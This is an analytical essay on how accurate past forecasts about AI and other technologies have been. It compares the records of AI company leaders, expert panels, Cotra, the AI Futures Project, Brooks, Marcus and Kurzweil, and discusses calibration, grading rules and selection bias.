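LEAP's demanding definition of AGI explains part of the difference. Forecasts about jobs are easier to compare. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to *grow* by 2% by the end of 2030. In August 2025, Musk replied "Your estimates are about right" to a post on X that said AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, a forecast that is incompatible with the experts' under any definition. Amodei made a less extreme forecast in May 2025, that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and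 20% within one to five years.

Murphy and colleagues quote experts who gave the leaders' past misses as a reason to doubt their new forecasts. One cited Amodei's coding forecast, and another cited Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars. The Amodei example is less persuasive now than it was in 2025, because AI did reach 90% of the code written at Anthropic about a year after the deadline.

One company leader has already forecast progress on the Millennium Prize problems more accurately than the LEAP panel. Hassabis's estimate of 18 months was off by only about two months, although a rival company reached a solution first. The median LEAP expert thought a solution by 2027 was unlikely.

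### Overconfidence among finance chiefs

No study has measured how well calibrated AI company leaders are, because they have published too few forecasts with probabilities. The best evidence about executives in general comes from finance. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied more than 13,000 of chief financial officers' forecasts of the US stock market.

Every quarter for about ten years, a survey asked these executives what return they expected from the S&P 500 index over the next year. They also gave a range, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it and a one-in-ten chance that it would fall above it. The actual return fell inside these 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

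If the forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the ranges, the ranges would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the results. The exact multiple is uncertain because thousands of people were forecasting the same few outcomes. Ten years contain only ten separate one-year returns, and one of those years included the crash of 2008.

Finance chiefs can't control the stock market and gained nothing by exaggerating in a survey, so their overconfidence suggests that AI leaders could be overconfident even when they are completely sincere. Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives who gave too narrow a range for the market tended to do the same for their own companies' projects, and that their companies invested and borrowed more. The project forecasts are closer to the ones that the head of an AI laboratory makes.

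The study can't show whether AI leaders' dates are too early, because a narrow range can miss on either side. It is a reason to make Amodei's "three to six months" a much wider range, but not by itself a reason to move the range later. The stock market is also very hard to predict, while AI progress has followed fairly steady trends that a well-informed person might be able to extend. A survey asking AI executives for 80% ranges on benchmark scores and revenue would be far more useful and would produce results within a year.

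### Incentives and inside knowledge

Company leaders gain when other people believe in rapid AI progress, because investors supply money and talented researchers want to join. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November as part of an attempt to sell shares to the public for the first time. An investor who expects AI to transform the economy by 2028 will probably pay more for those shares than one who expects it in 2050.

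Leaders' forecasts could be too early on average without any lying or deliberate hype. People who expected slow progress were less likely to start an AI company, so those who did start one might make equally bold forecasts even if they had nothing to sell.

The incentive does not always favour exaggeration. A company can be sued for overstating its prospects in a share prospectus, and one that forecasts low revenue can look good later by beating the forecast. Redwood Research trusts Anthropic's precise, official figures more than Amodei's improvised remarks because more people check the figures before publication. For example, Amodei's spoken claims about Claude's share of the code were too high, while the company's written measurement for May 2026 was deliberately conservative.

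Leaders' spending is another test of whether they believe their own dates. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if a "country of geniuses" in a data centre was so close. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei was confident about the technology but said that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. If a company plans for revenue to grow tenfold a year and that growth comes a year late, it earns only a tenth of what it planned for. Amodei's caution is compatible with a sincere belief in early AGI, but it also shows that he wouldn't stake the company on an exact date.

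The case for listening to company leaders is that they work with new models before release and know how well the next training run is going. For example, Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its release. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much the model helped them, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI.

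Inside knowledge has limits, however. Anthropic thought the staff's estimate was somewhat too high, partly because programmers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. According to Europa Press, the company warned in its prospectus that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might notice a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. It also said there that it could "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. It based this claim on expectations about future models, not on measurements of current ones.

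Inside knowledge should have been ideal for Amodei's coding forecast, which covered the next six months and, according to his own defence of it, was about Anthropic. When he made the forecast, he was in a position to know that Claude was writing only a few per cent of the company's merged code. He correctly predicted that this share would soon rise extremely fast, which few outsiders expected, but he was wrong about how long the rise would take.

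Developers learn a lot from an unreleased model about what the public will see in the next few months, but much less about whether AI will be able to do every office job in 2030, and perhaps nothing about how quickly employers would adopt it. In LEAP, industry panelists did not give noticeably earlier forecasts than the other experts, as they should have if working in the industry revealed that AGI was only two years away. This is weak evidence, because few panelists worked at a top lab, and the people who know most about unreleased models may be the least willing to share what they know in a survey.

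## Whether optimists and sceptics are both miscalibrated

Company leaders who expect AI to change everything soon have missed many of their predicted dates. Some of their critics' forecasts have failed just as clearly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades checking whether political forecasters with opposite outlooks were equally unreliable.

### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Between the mid-1980s and 2003 they made about 28,000 forecasts. A typical question offered three futures, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the expert gave each a probability. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three an equal chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent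 trends.

Tetlock also asked the experts about their beliefs. "Boomsters" expected human ingenuity to overcome most problems, and "doomsters" expected resources to run out. The experts' accuracy was only weakly related to which group they belonged to or whether they were on the political left or right.

Forecasters' style of thinking was a better guide to their accuracy. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explained everything with one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more about a subject gave them more ways to defend their theory.

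This helps explain why outlook mattered so little. Forecasters with one big theory give probabilities that are too extreme, whether they are doomsters who are too sure of disaster or boomsters who are too sure of success. Comparing all doomsters with all boomsters therefore hides this overconfidence.

Hedgehogs could reply that raising several false alarms may be better than missing one disaster. Tetlock rescored the forecasts with allowances for such preferences and for near misses. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs shrank but didn't disappear.

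The finding may not fully apply to AI. Tetlock's boomsters expected good futures, whereas an AI optimist, as the term is used here, expects fast change and may dread it. Tetlock's questions also covered dozens of countries, some of which did well and some badly, so neither outlook had a lasting advantage. Most AI forecasts depend on a single trend, so if progress is fast for five years, everyone who expected that, hedgehogs included, will seem to have good judgment.

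### Forecasters who expected fast progress

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. When the project graded the scenario's first nine months, it found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

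The single figure covers very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The leading company's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

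The result for METR's time horizon depends on which prediction it is measured against. Progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of the project's model, but 66% of the pace shown on the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for what the project told them.

A scenario is one possible path, and its dates can be earlier than the forecasters' central estimates, so a pace of 65% is not clear evidence that they were too optimistic about dates. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* gives the project's original median for a "superhuman coder" as roughly 2028. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in late 2027, by the project's own calculation, or in mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Progress was therefore behind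 the scenario but still roughly in line with the median forecast.

The project's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, and after more than a year of evidence they were roughly back where they started. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a similar coding milestone was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved the project's dates slightly earlier again.

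Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment isn't independent.

Ajeya Cotra's record is more varied. In December 2024 she entered forecasts for 2025 in the AI Digest survey. Her review for Planned Obsolescence found that they were too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion, but the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was too low. With the correct starting figure, the growth she expected would still have produced only about $24 billion.

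Cotra noted that this is the opposite of the common belief that people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness. FrontierMath was the only benchmark on which she didn't overestimate AI's score, because she answered about a week before OpenAI announced o3.

Cotra's errors changed direction in her forecasts for 2026. In January she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By February a new Anthropic model had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March she called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

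She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. The table summarises her mid-August grades, published in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Finish a Pokémon game: done | Match top players at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
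| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute story: not yet | A festival-quality short film: not done |
| Designing games | A simple visual novel: probably done | A first-rate text game: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated. They implied that AI would complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and by August it had completed about three easier tasks and perhaps one harder one. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

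Cotra's best-known forecast was much more cautious. In 2020 she estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with quantities from biology, such as the computing power of a human brain. The estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges it about twenty years too late, and Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but her revisions suggest that the same person can predict AGI too late and still overestimate next year's test scores.

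### The sceptics' records

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are "no earlier than" forecasts, in which he predicts that something won't happen before a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic".

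In 2018 Brooks offended some people by predicting that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 they were still below 8.5%. He also predicted that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would grow out of existing research. Large language models fit this well, though he admits that he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the date.

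Brooks expected conversational AI that could remember long-term context to be in widespread use by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic. He also hoped for laboratory demonstrations of robots that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, but has seen none that convince him.

Brooks's most important miss from being too sceptical is about driverless taxis. He predicted that before 2032, no driverless service in a major US city would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points. By his own account, Waymo had a service in San Francisco in 2024 that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as a simple miss, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck.

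Brooks's distinction between taxis that rely on remote help and those that don't is reasonable, but he applies it inconsistently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) counts taxis with remote help as driverless when he judges a separate forecast, that driverless services won't reach 50 large US cities before 2028. He does this to make the test harder for himself, and he still expects to pass. If he also counted them for his 2032 forecast, that forecast would fail.

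"No earlier than" forecasts are also easy to get right. Brooks predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He has already marked this as correct, and thinks the real date is "much, much further away". The forecast would get the same mark whether such robots arrived in 2028 or 2090. His record shows that he is good at spotting dates that are too early, but it is much less useful for estimating when things will happen.

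In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, his calibration was excellent.

But many of the predictions were very safe. The original list, in Marcus's *Review of past predictions*, includes nine forecasts that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations and weak US regulation. Another was that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Someone who knew little about AI could have got most of these right by assuming that 2026 would begin much as 2025 had. They were still useful replies to people like Elon Musk, who expected AI to be smarter than any human by then.

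Marcus did worse when he predicted a change. He suggested with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between the spring and October. He says he was also "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round. One of his predictions of change for 2026 did come true. AI became an election issue in the US midterms, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in November.

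Marcus's grades for his own predictions also depend on what counts as progress. He described 2024 as a year of GPT-4-level models "with incremental changes" and gave himself full marks, noting OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception. He was judging progress by whether OpenAI had released a model it was willing to call GPT-5. Someone who judged it by o3's test results would probably have given him a lower grade.

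*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, summarises a larger count of 2,218 claims that Marcus made from 2022 to 2026. He was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best on specific technical criticisms. Claude and ChatGPT graded the claims, so the result is only suggestive.

Ed Zitron, a writer who attacks the AI industry, has a much worse record. Luu reports in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models couldn't improve further, for fundamental reasons. In January 2026 he still said they were "basically the same as they were a year ago", although benchmark scores had risen sharply during 2025. He also thought it absurd that Google's Gemini could reach 500 million users by the end of 2025, but it reached 750 million.

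Luu tried to choose the predictions fairly. He asked ChatGPT for a list without telling it to favour hits or misses, checked the original posts and removed claims that could hardly fail, such as the claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. But Luu started the review after seeing a post that mocked Zitron's record, and people are more likely to notice a forecaster who has failed badly.

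More careful people have also been wrong about what AI couldn't do. In 2023 Taylor wrote about a word puzzle that language models couldn't solve. The puzzle was to write exactly 20 words, with two words repeated twice in a row and two repeated three times in a row. She thought models might learn to solve this exact puzzle by 2025, but would probably still fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy. She now grades that prediction as false and says she underestimated the models. The president of the Clay Institute was just as doubtful about AI solving the Millennium Prize problems, 15 months before OpenAI's system solved one.

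### Which predictions get checked

Every year Taylor collects predictions about AI on the website LessWrong and grades those that have come due. In her review of 2025, she found that they "mostly overestimate" progress. Of the 12 predictions she graded, nine overestimated progress, one (her own about the puzzle) underestimated it, one was partly right, and one (by Marcus) was correct.

Several of the nine were late by a year or less:

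- Someone gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A different OpenAI system did so in September 2026.
- Another predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score then was about 37%, but Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.
- A third expected an open model as good as o3 by the third quarter of 2025, and DeepSeek released one that scored about as well in the fourth.

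Taylor also marked Dario Amodei's forecast about code as false, but it came true about a year late for Anthropic's own merged code. By contrast, a prediction that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months has not come close to coming true.

Taylor points out that her sample isn't neutral, because people who make notable predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect something impressive. Someone who expects little to happen has less reason to post about it.

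An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people guess when AI will reach some milestone, and it arrives at the end of 2030. Their guesses form a bell curve centred on the correct date, with a standard deviation of four years, so the group has no bias. By the end of 2025, about 106 of the guessed dates have passed, and by the end of 2029 about 400 have, so those guesses are known to be too early. The 500 or so guesses that are too late can't be shown to be wrong until the milestone arrives, when they all fail at once.

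A reviewer in 2026 would therefore conclude that people overestimate AI, but the same review in 2031 would find no such bias. Sceptical forecasts can be proved wrong early but take a long time to confirm. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's economic effects will take decades can't earn a full mark before the 2040s.

A sceptic can build a good record by making a fresh forecast every year. Suppose someone says "no AGI this year" each January from 2025, and AGI arrives in 2035. That person will be right ten times out of eleven, a hit rate of 91%, while someone who says "AGI this year" every January will be right only once. A reader in 2030 could not have learned from either record how many years were left. A better test is to ask both people for a probability for each of the next ten years, so that the sceptic has to say when the risk of being wrong becomes serious.

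### Whether the two sides make different mistakes

The records only partly support the claim that optimists are wrong about dates and about how fast people will adopt AI, while sceptics are wrong about what it can do.

| Forecaster | Expected too much | Expected too little |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for 2025 | Software benchmark, company valuation | Revenue, slightly |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Most benchmarks, public concern about AI | Revenue |
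| Cotra, for 2026 | Nothing clear by August | Software time horizon, mathematics |
| Brooks | Electric cars, care robots, conversational AI | Driverless taxis, if remote help is allowed |
| Marcus | Harm from misinformation | Investors' enthusiasm |
| Zitron | – | Model improvement, Gemini's users |

Zitron's failed predictions about model improvement fit the summary, as do the predictions in Taylor's sample that came true late. Revenue does not fit, because the optimists underestimated how much customers would pay. The software benchmark does not fit either, because optimists overestimated capability. The expert panels mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but they also expected too much in slower-moving areas like clean energy.

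Brooks offers a better explanation. He argues that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the whole economy move at different speeds, and that people mistakenly assume one speed for all of them. A new model can solve a mathematics problem on the day it is finished. Driverless taxis need vehicles, permits and support staff in every city, and robots that care for elderly people need hands that nobody has yet built. Chatbot revenue can grow quickly because an office worker can subscribe in minutes. Brooks's scepticism has therefore been most accurate about physical machines, which are also what he knows most about.

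Nobody seems to have tested whether foxes forecast AI better than hedgehogs, but the records here are at least compatible with the idea that they do. Cotra and the AI Futures Project publish numbers, grade themselves and have made errors in both directions. Zitron and Musk have made the same kind of error year after year, which suggests that their earlier misses didn't change their minds much. Six or seven well-known people are far too few to settle this, and those who grade themselves may be people who had reason to expect a good grade.

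### Why the middle may be wrong too

If both sides have been wrong, a reader may want to average their forecasts, which is reasonable protection against overconfidence. Suppose an optimist gives an event a 90% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. One will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the other 0.81, an average of 0.41. Their midpoint, 50%, will score 0.25 whatever happens, so a reader who can't tell which forecaster is better should prefer it.

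But the errors don't show that 50% is the right probability. If events of this kind happen 90% of the time, the optimist's average score will be 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The midpoint also depends on who is in the argument. If one person expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2060, the midpoint is 2044. If someone who expects it in 2100 replaces the second person, the midpoint becomes 2064, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

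Compromise would have made Cotra's forecasts for 2026 less accurate. Several people whose views she respects told her that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish, but AI reached the milestones faster than she had expected. Brooks's forecast for electric cars was too high, and a compromise with the enthusiasts who called him a pessimist would have been even further off.

If optimists and sceptics are wrong about different questions, that is an even weaker reason to compromise between their views. An optimist may be wrong about white-collar jobs while a sceptic is wrong about mathematics. In that case, it makes sense to expect slow change in jobs and fast progress in mathematics, since predicting a medium pace for both would be wrong on both questions.

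### Fast progress and good outcomes

Forecasts of how fast AI will progress and how much harm it will do need separate scores. Kokotajlo and Cotra expect fast progress and worry about it. Marcus doubts that AGI is close but worries about existing AI. Brooks regards slow progress as bad news because he expects that many people who are now middle-aged will have no one to care for them in old age and that robots won't be ready to help.

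In December 2022, Marcus warned that AI-generated misinformation would spread and do serious damage. It did spread, but two years later he reported that the effects had been "less than I feared". A single grade for the warning would hide either that he was right about the spread or that he has so far been too pessimistic about the damage.

A year without a disaster is a failed prediction only for those who predicted a disaster that year, though people sometimes count it against anyone who worries about AI. In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of December, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI. She wrote that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen. If humans are still in control on New Year's Day, her 0.5% forecast will have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.000025. A forecast of zero would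 score 0, but the two forecasts are too close for one year's outcome to show which was better.

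## What the record of older technology forecasts shows

Most forecasts about transformative AI can't be checked for years, but researchers have graded several large collections of older forecasts about other technologies. The hit rates range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the graders counted as a hit.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had eight people with varied scientific backgrounds rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 was for a good prediction that had come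 true, and a 3 was for "Not Yet".

Muehlhauser (2017) reports that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and that about 45% passed. This rule is strict, since a forecast rated 2 by six judges and 3 by the other two would average 2.25 and fail. The four best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years, and mining with nuclear explosives.

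The futurist Hines later graded the same list alone, trying to be tough, and judged 49% of the forecasts correct and another 25% close. The two strict gradings agree quite well, but a lenient grader who accepted near misses could have reported 74%.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends that computing already had in 1967, with capabilities rising and costs falling, which made long-range forecasts easier.

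A less flattering explanation is that Kahn and Wiener may have been equally enthusiastic about everything and right only where progress kept up with them. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) argues that anyone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. A list of things that will exist by 2000 does well in any field that moves faster than expected. Albright's ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations because they don't cover innovations that Kahn and Wiener failed to list.

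Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on the list. This remark is ambiguous, and Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but rejects it because of a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each item on the main list must have seemed more than 83% likely to them. If they gave all 100 items a probability of 90% and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

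Karnofsky is more forgiving in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He argues that people often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they presented them as near certainties. Poor calibration and poor foresight are indeed different faults, but nobody asked other well-informed people in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so it is hard to say how much foresight a 45% hit rate required.

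### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) graded hundreds of forecasts and tested whether nine attributes affected their accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking 11 years or more ahead.

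A forecast counted as a success if the event missed the predicted date, early or late, by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A technology predicted in 1980 for 1990 had to arrive between 1987 and 1993, and one predicted that year for 2000 had to arrive between 1994 and 2006. Long-range forecasts failed more often despite their wider windows.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a very different result. It covers 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a news magazine article, a think tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. A typical forecast was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

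The two rules can disagree. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a laser-guided tank shell for 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count a hit, because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count a miss, because it arrived before their window opened in mid-2012. Both rules penalise forecasters who expected too much, but Fye and colleagues' rule also penalises those who were too cautious.

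Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways too. A technology counted if any developed country had tested a working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it. They also left out forecasts too vague to grade. The result still depends on how they add up the scores:

| What counts as a success | Share of the 81 forecasts |
|---|---|
| More than half true | 73% |
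| Average score, with partial credit | 76% |
| At least half true | 81% |
| A promising direction that researchers are still pursuing | 89% |

Research can look promising for decades without producing anything, so the last figure isn't really a measure of accuracy. Kott was the chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, so they also had some interest in finding long-range forecasts useful for planning research. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a later summary for the NATO Defense College, gave the accuracy as "76% or better".

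The results match Albright's on one point, the higher accuracy of forecasts about information. Forecasts about topics such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. The difference is probably not due to chance. But Kay's objection applies here too, because information technology advanced quickly between the 1990s and 2018.

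The effect of the time horizon is less certain. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to Fye and colleagues' work, focused on long-range forecasts. The follow-up treated every forecast as a claim that something would *first* happen in about a given year, which led to some strange verdicts. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

Accuracy may also fall faster for some people than for others as they forecast further ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance that far ahead, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before the close. Nobody knows how far beyond a year their advantage lasts.

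### Three science fiction writers

Forecasts often attract attention because they came true, so Karnofsky looked for forecasters who were famous for something else. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Arb searched only their nonfiction, and about a third of it. The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and its percentages exclude ambiguous ones.

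| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Technology alone | Effects on the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

All three did better at predicting what machines would be able to do than at predicting what people would do with them. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found the same difference in earlier American predictions. Fewer than half came true, and those about technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Most levels of the TRS are defined by effects on society, so they are likely to be harder to predict than technical capabilities.

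Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction, meaning how far it departed from conventional wisdom at the time. On the most difficult ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. Clarke got 14 of 24, which is better than his overall rate. Clarke may have been unusually good at bold predictions, or the ratings may not measure difficulty very well.

Asimov's best predictions are impressive. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road by then.

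The grades are uncertain. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed the writer's average horizon, and some predictions were graded as failures for missing deadlines the writer never set. The wording also caused disagreements. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door". Arb took this to mean commercial trips and marked it wrong, but one reader thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be available to anyone willing to pay for it. Heinlein also predicted that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct, then changed the grade to ambiguous after the same reader objected.

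Asimov's hit rate would be 35% if all his ambiguous predictions counted as misses and 56% if they all counted as hits. This 21-point range, which results from vague wording, is larger than the difference between Asimov's and Heinlein's hit rates.

### Ray Kurzweil's four grades

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is best known for predicting that accelerating progress in computing will lead to superhuman AI. Assessments of his forecasting record differ widely.

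| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | 78% correct, or 86% including some that were "essentially correct" |
| Outside graders, 2013 | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About as many true as false |
| Outside graders, 2020 | Made in 1999 about 2019 | 52% completely false; almost three times as many false as true |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

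The graders disagree partly because they used different lists. The 2013 and 2020 results cover forecasts from the same book, but the second set of forecasts was for a date twice as far ahead. Luu graded the Wikipedia list because an article had cited it in support of the 86% figure.

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's 78% and the outsiders' result of about half for 2009. Only 12 predictions, or 8% of the total, were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Fye and colleagues would also have accepted a ten-year forecast that was two years late. Most of the gap must come from the choice of predictions or from how generously each grader read them.

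Luu's analysis of a prediction about life expectancy shows the effect of reading forecasts generously. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year", and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would never run out. According to Luu, the true increase was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Much of the worldwide increase came from poorer countries catching up, which couldn't continue indefinitely. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, which was 13 years away instead of the original ten.

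Karnofsky thinks Kurzweil's record is between "mediocre" and "fine", with some notable hits but dates that are too early. This seems like a fair summary of the outside gradings, but it doesn't fit Luu's 7%. A reader would have to check the individual predictions to decide which view is right.

Luu graded other futurists from Wikipedia's list just as harshly, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. His score is good evidence that he can recognise a bad bet, but conservative predictions are much easier to get right than the kind Kaku made.

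The more accurate forecasters in Luu's review had deep knowledge of their subject, while the futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything. But Luu chose the accurate forecasters from memory after all the futurists on his list had done badly, and he admits that this could bias the comparison.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". By 1985, no machine had come close. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

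Many of Simon's colleagues were more cautious than he was, though people often quote him to show that AI researchers always expect too much. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll, published by Donald Michie in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists on how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. The most common answer was more than 50 years, which was right by almost any definition. (The paper gives the answers as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people.) At a 2006 conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary, 82% of survey respondents thought machines that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist.

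Müller and Bostrom repeat the common belief that AI predictions cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when the question is asked. Their own survey comes close to that figure, but most other surveys don't.

| Survey | Event with even odds | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, AGI conference | Passing a Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011, conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
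| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016, AI Impacts | Doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | Same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023, AI Impacts | Same | 2047 | 24 |

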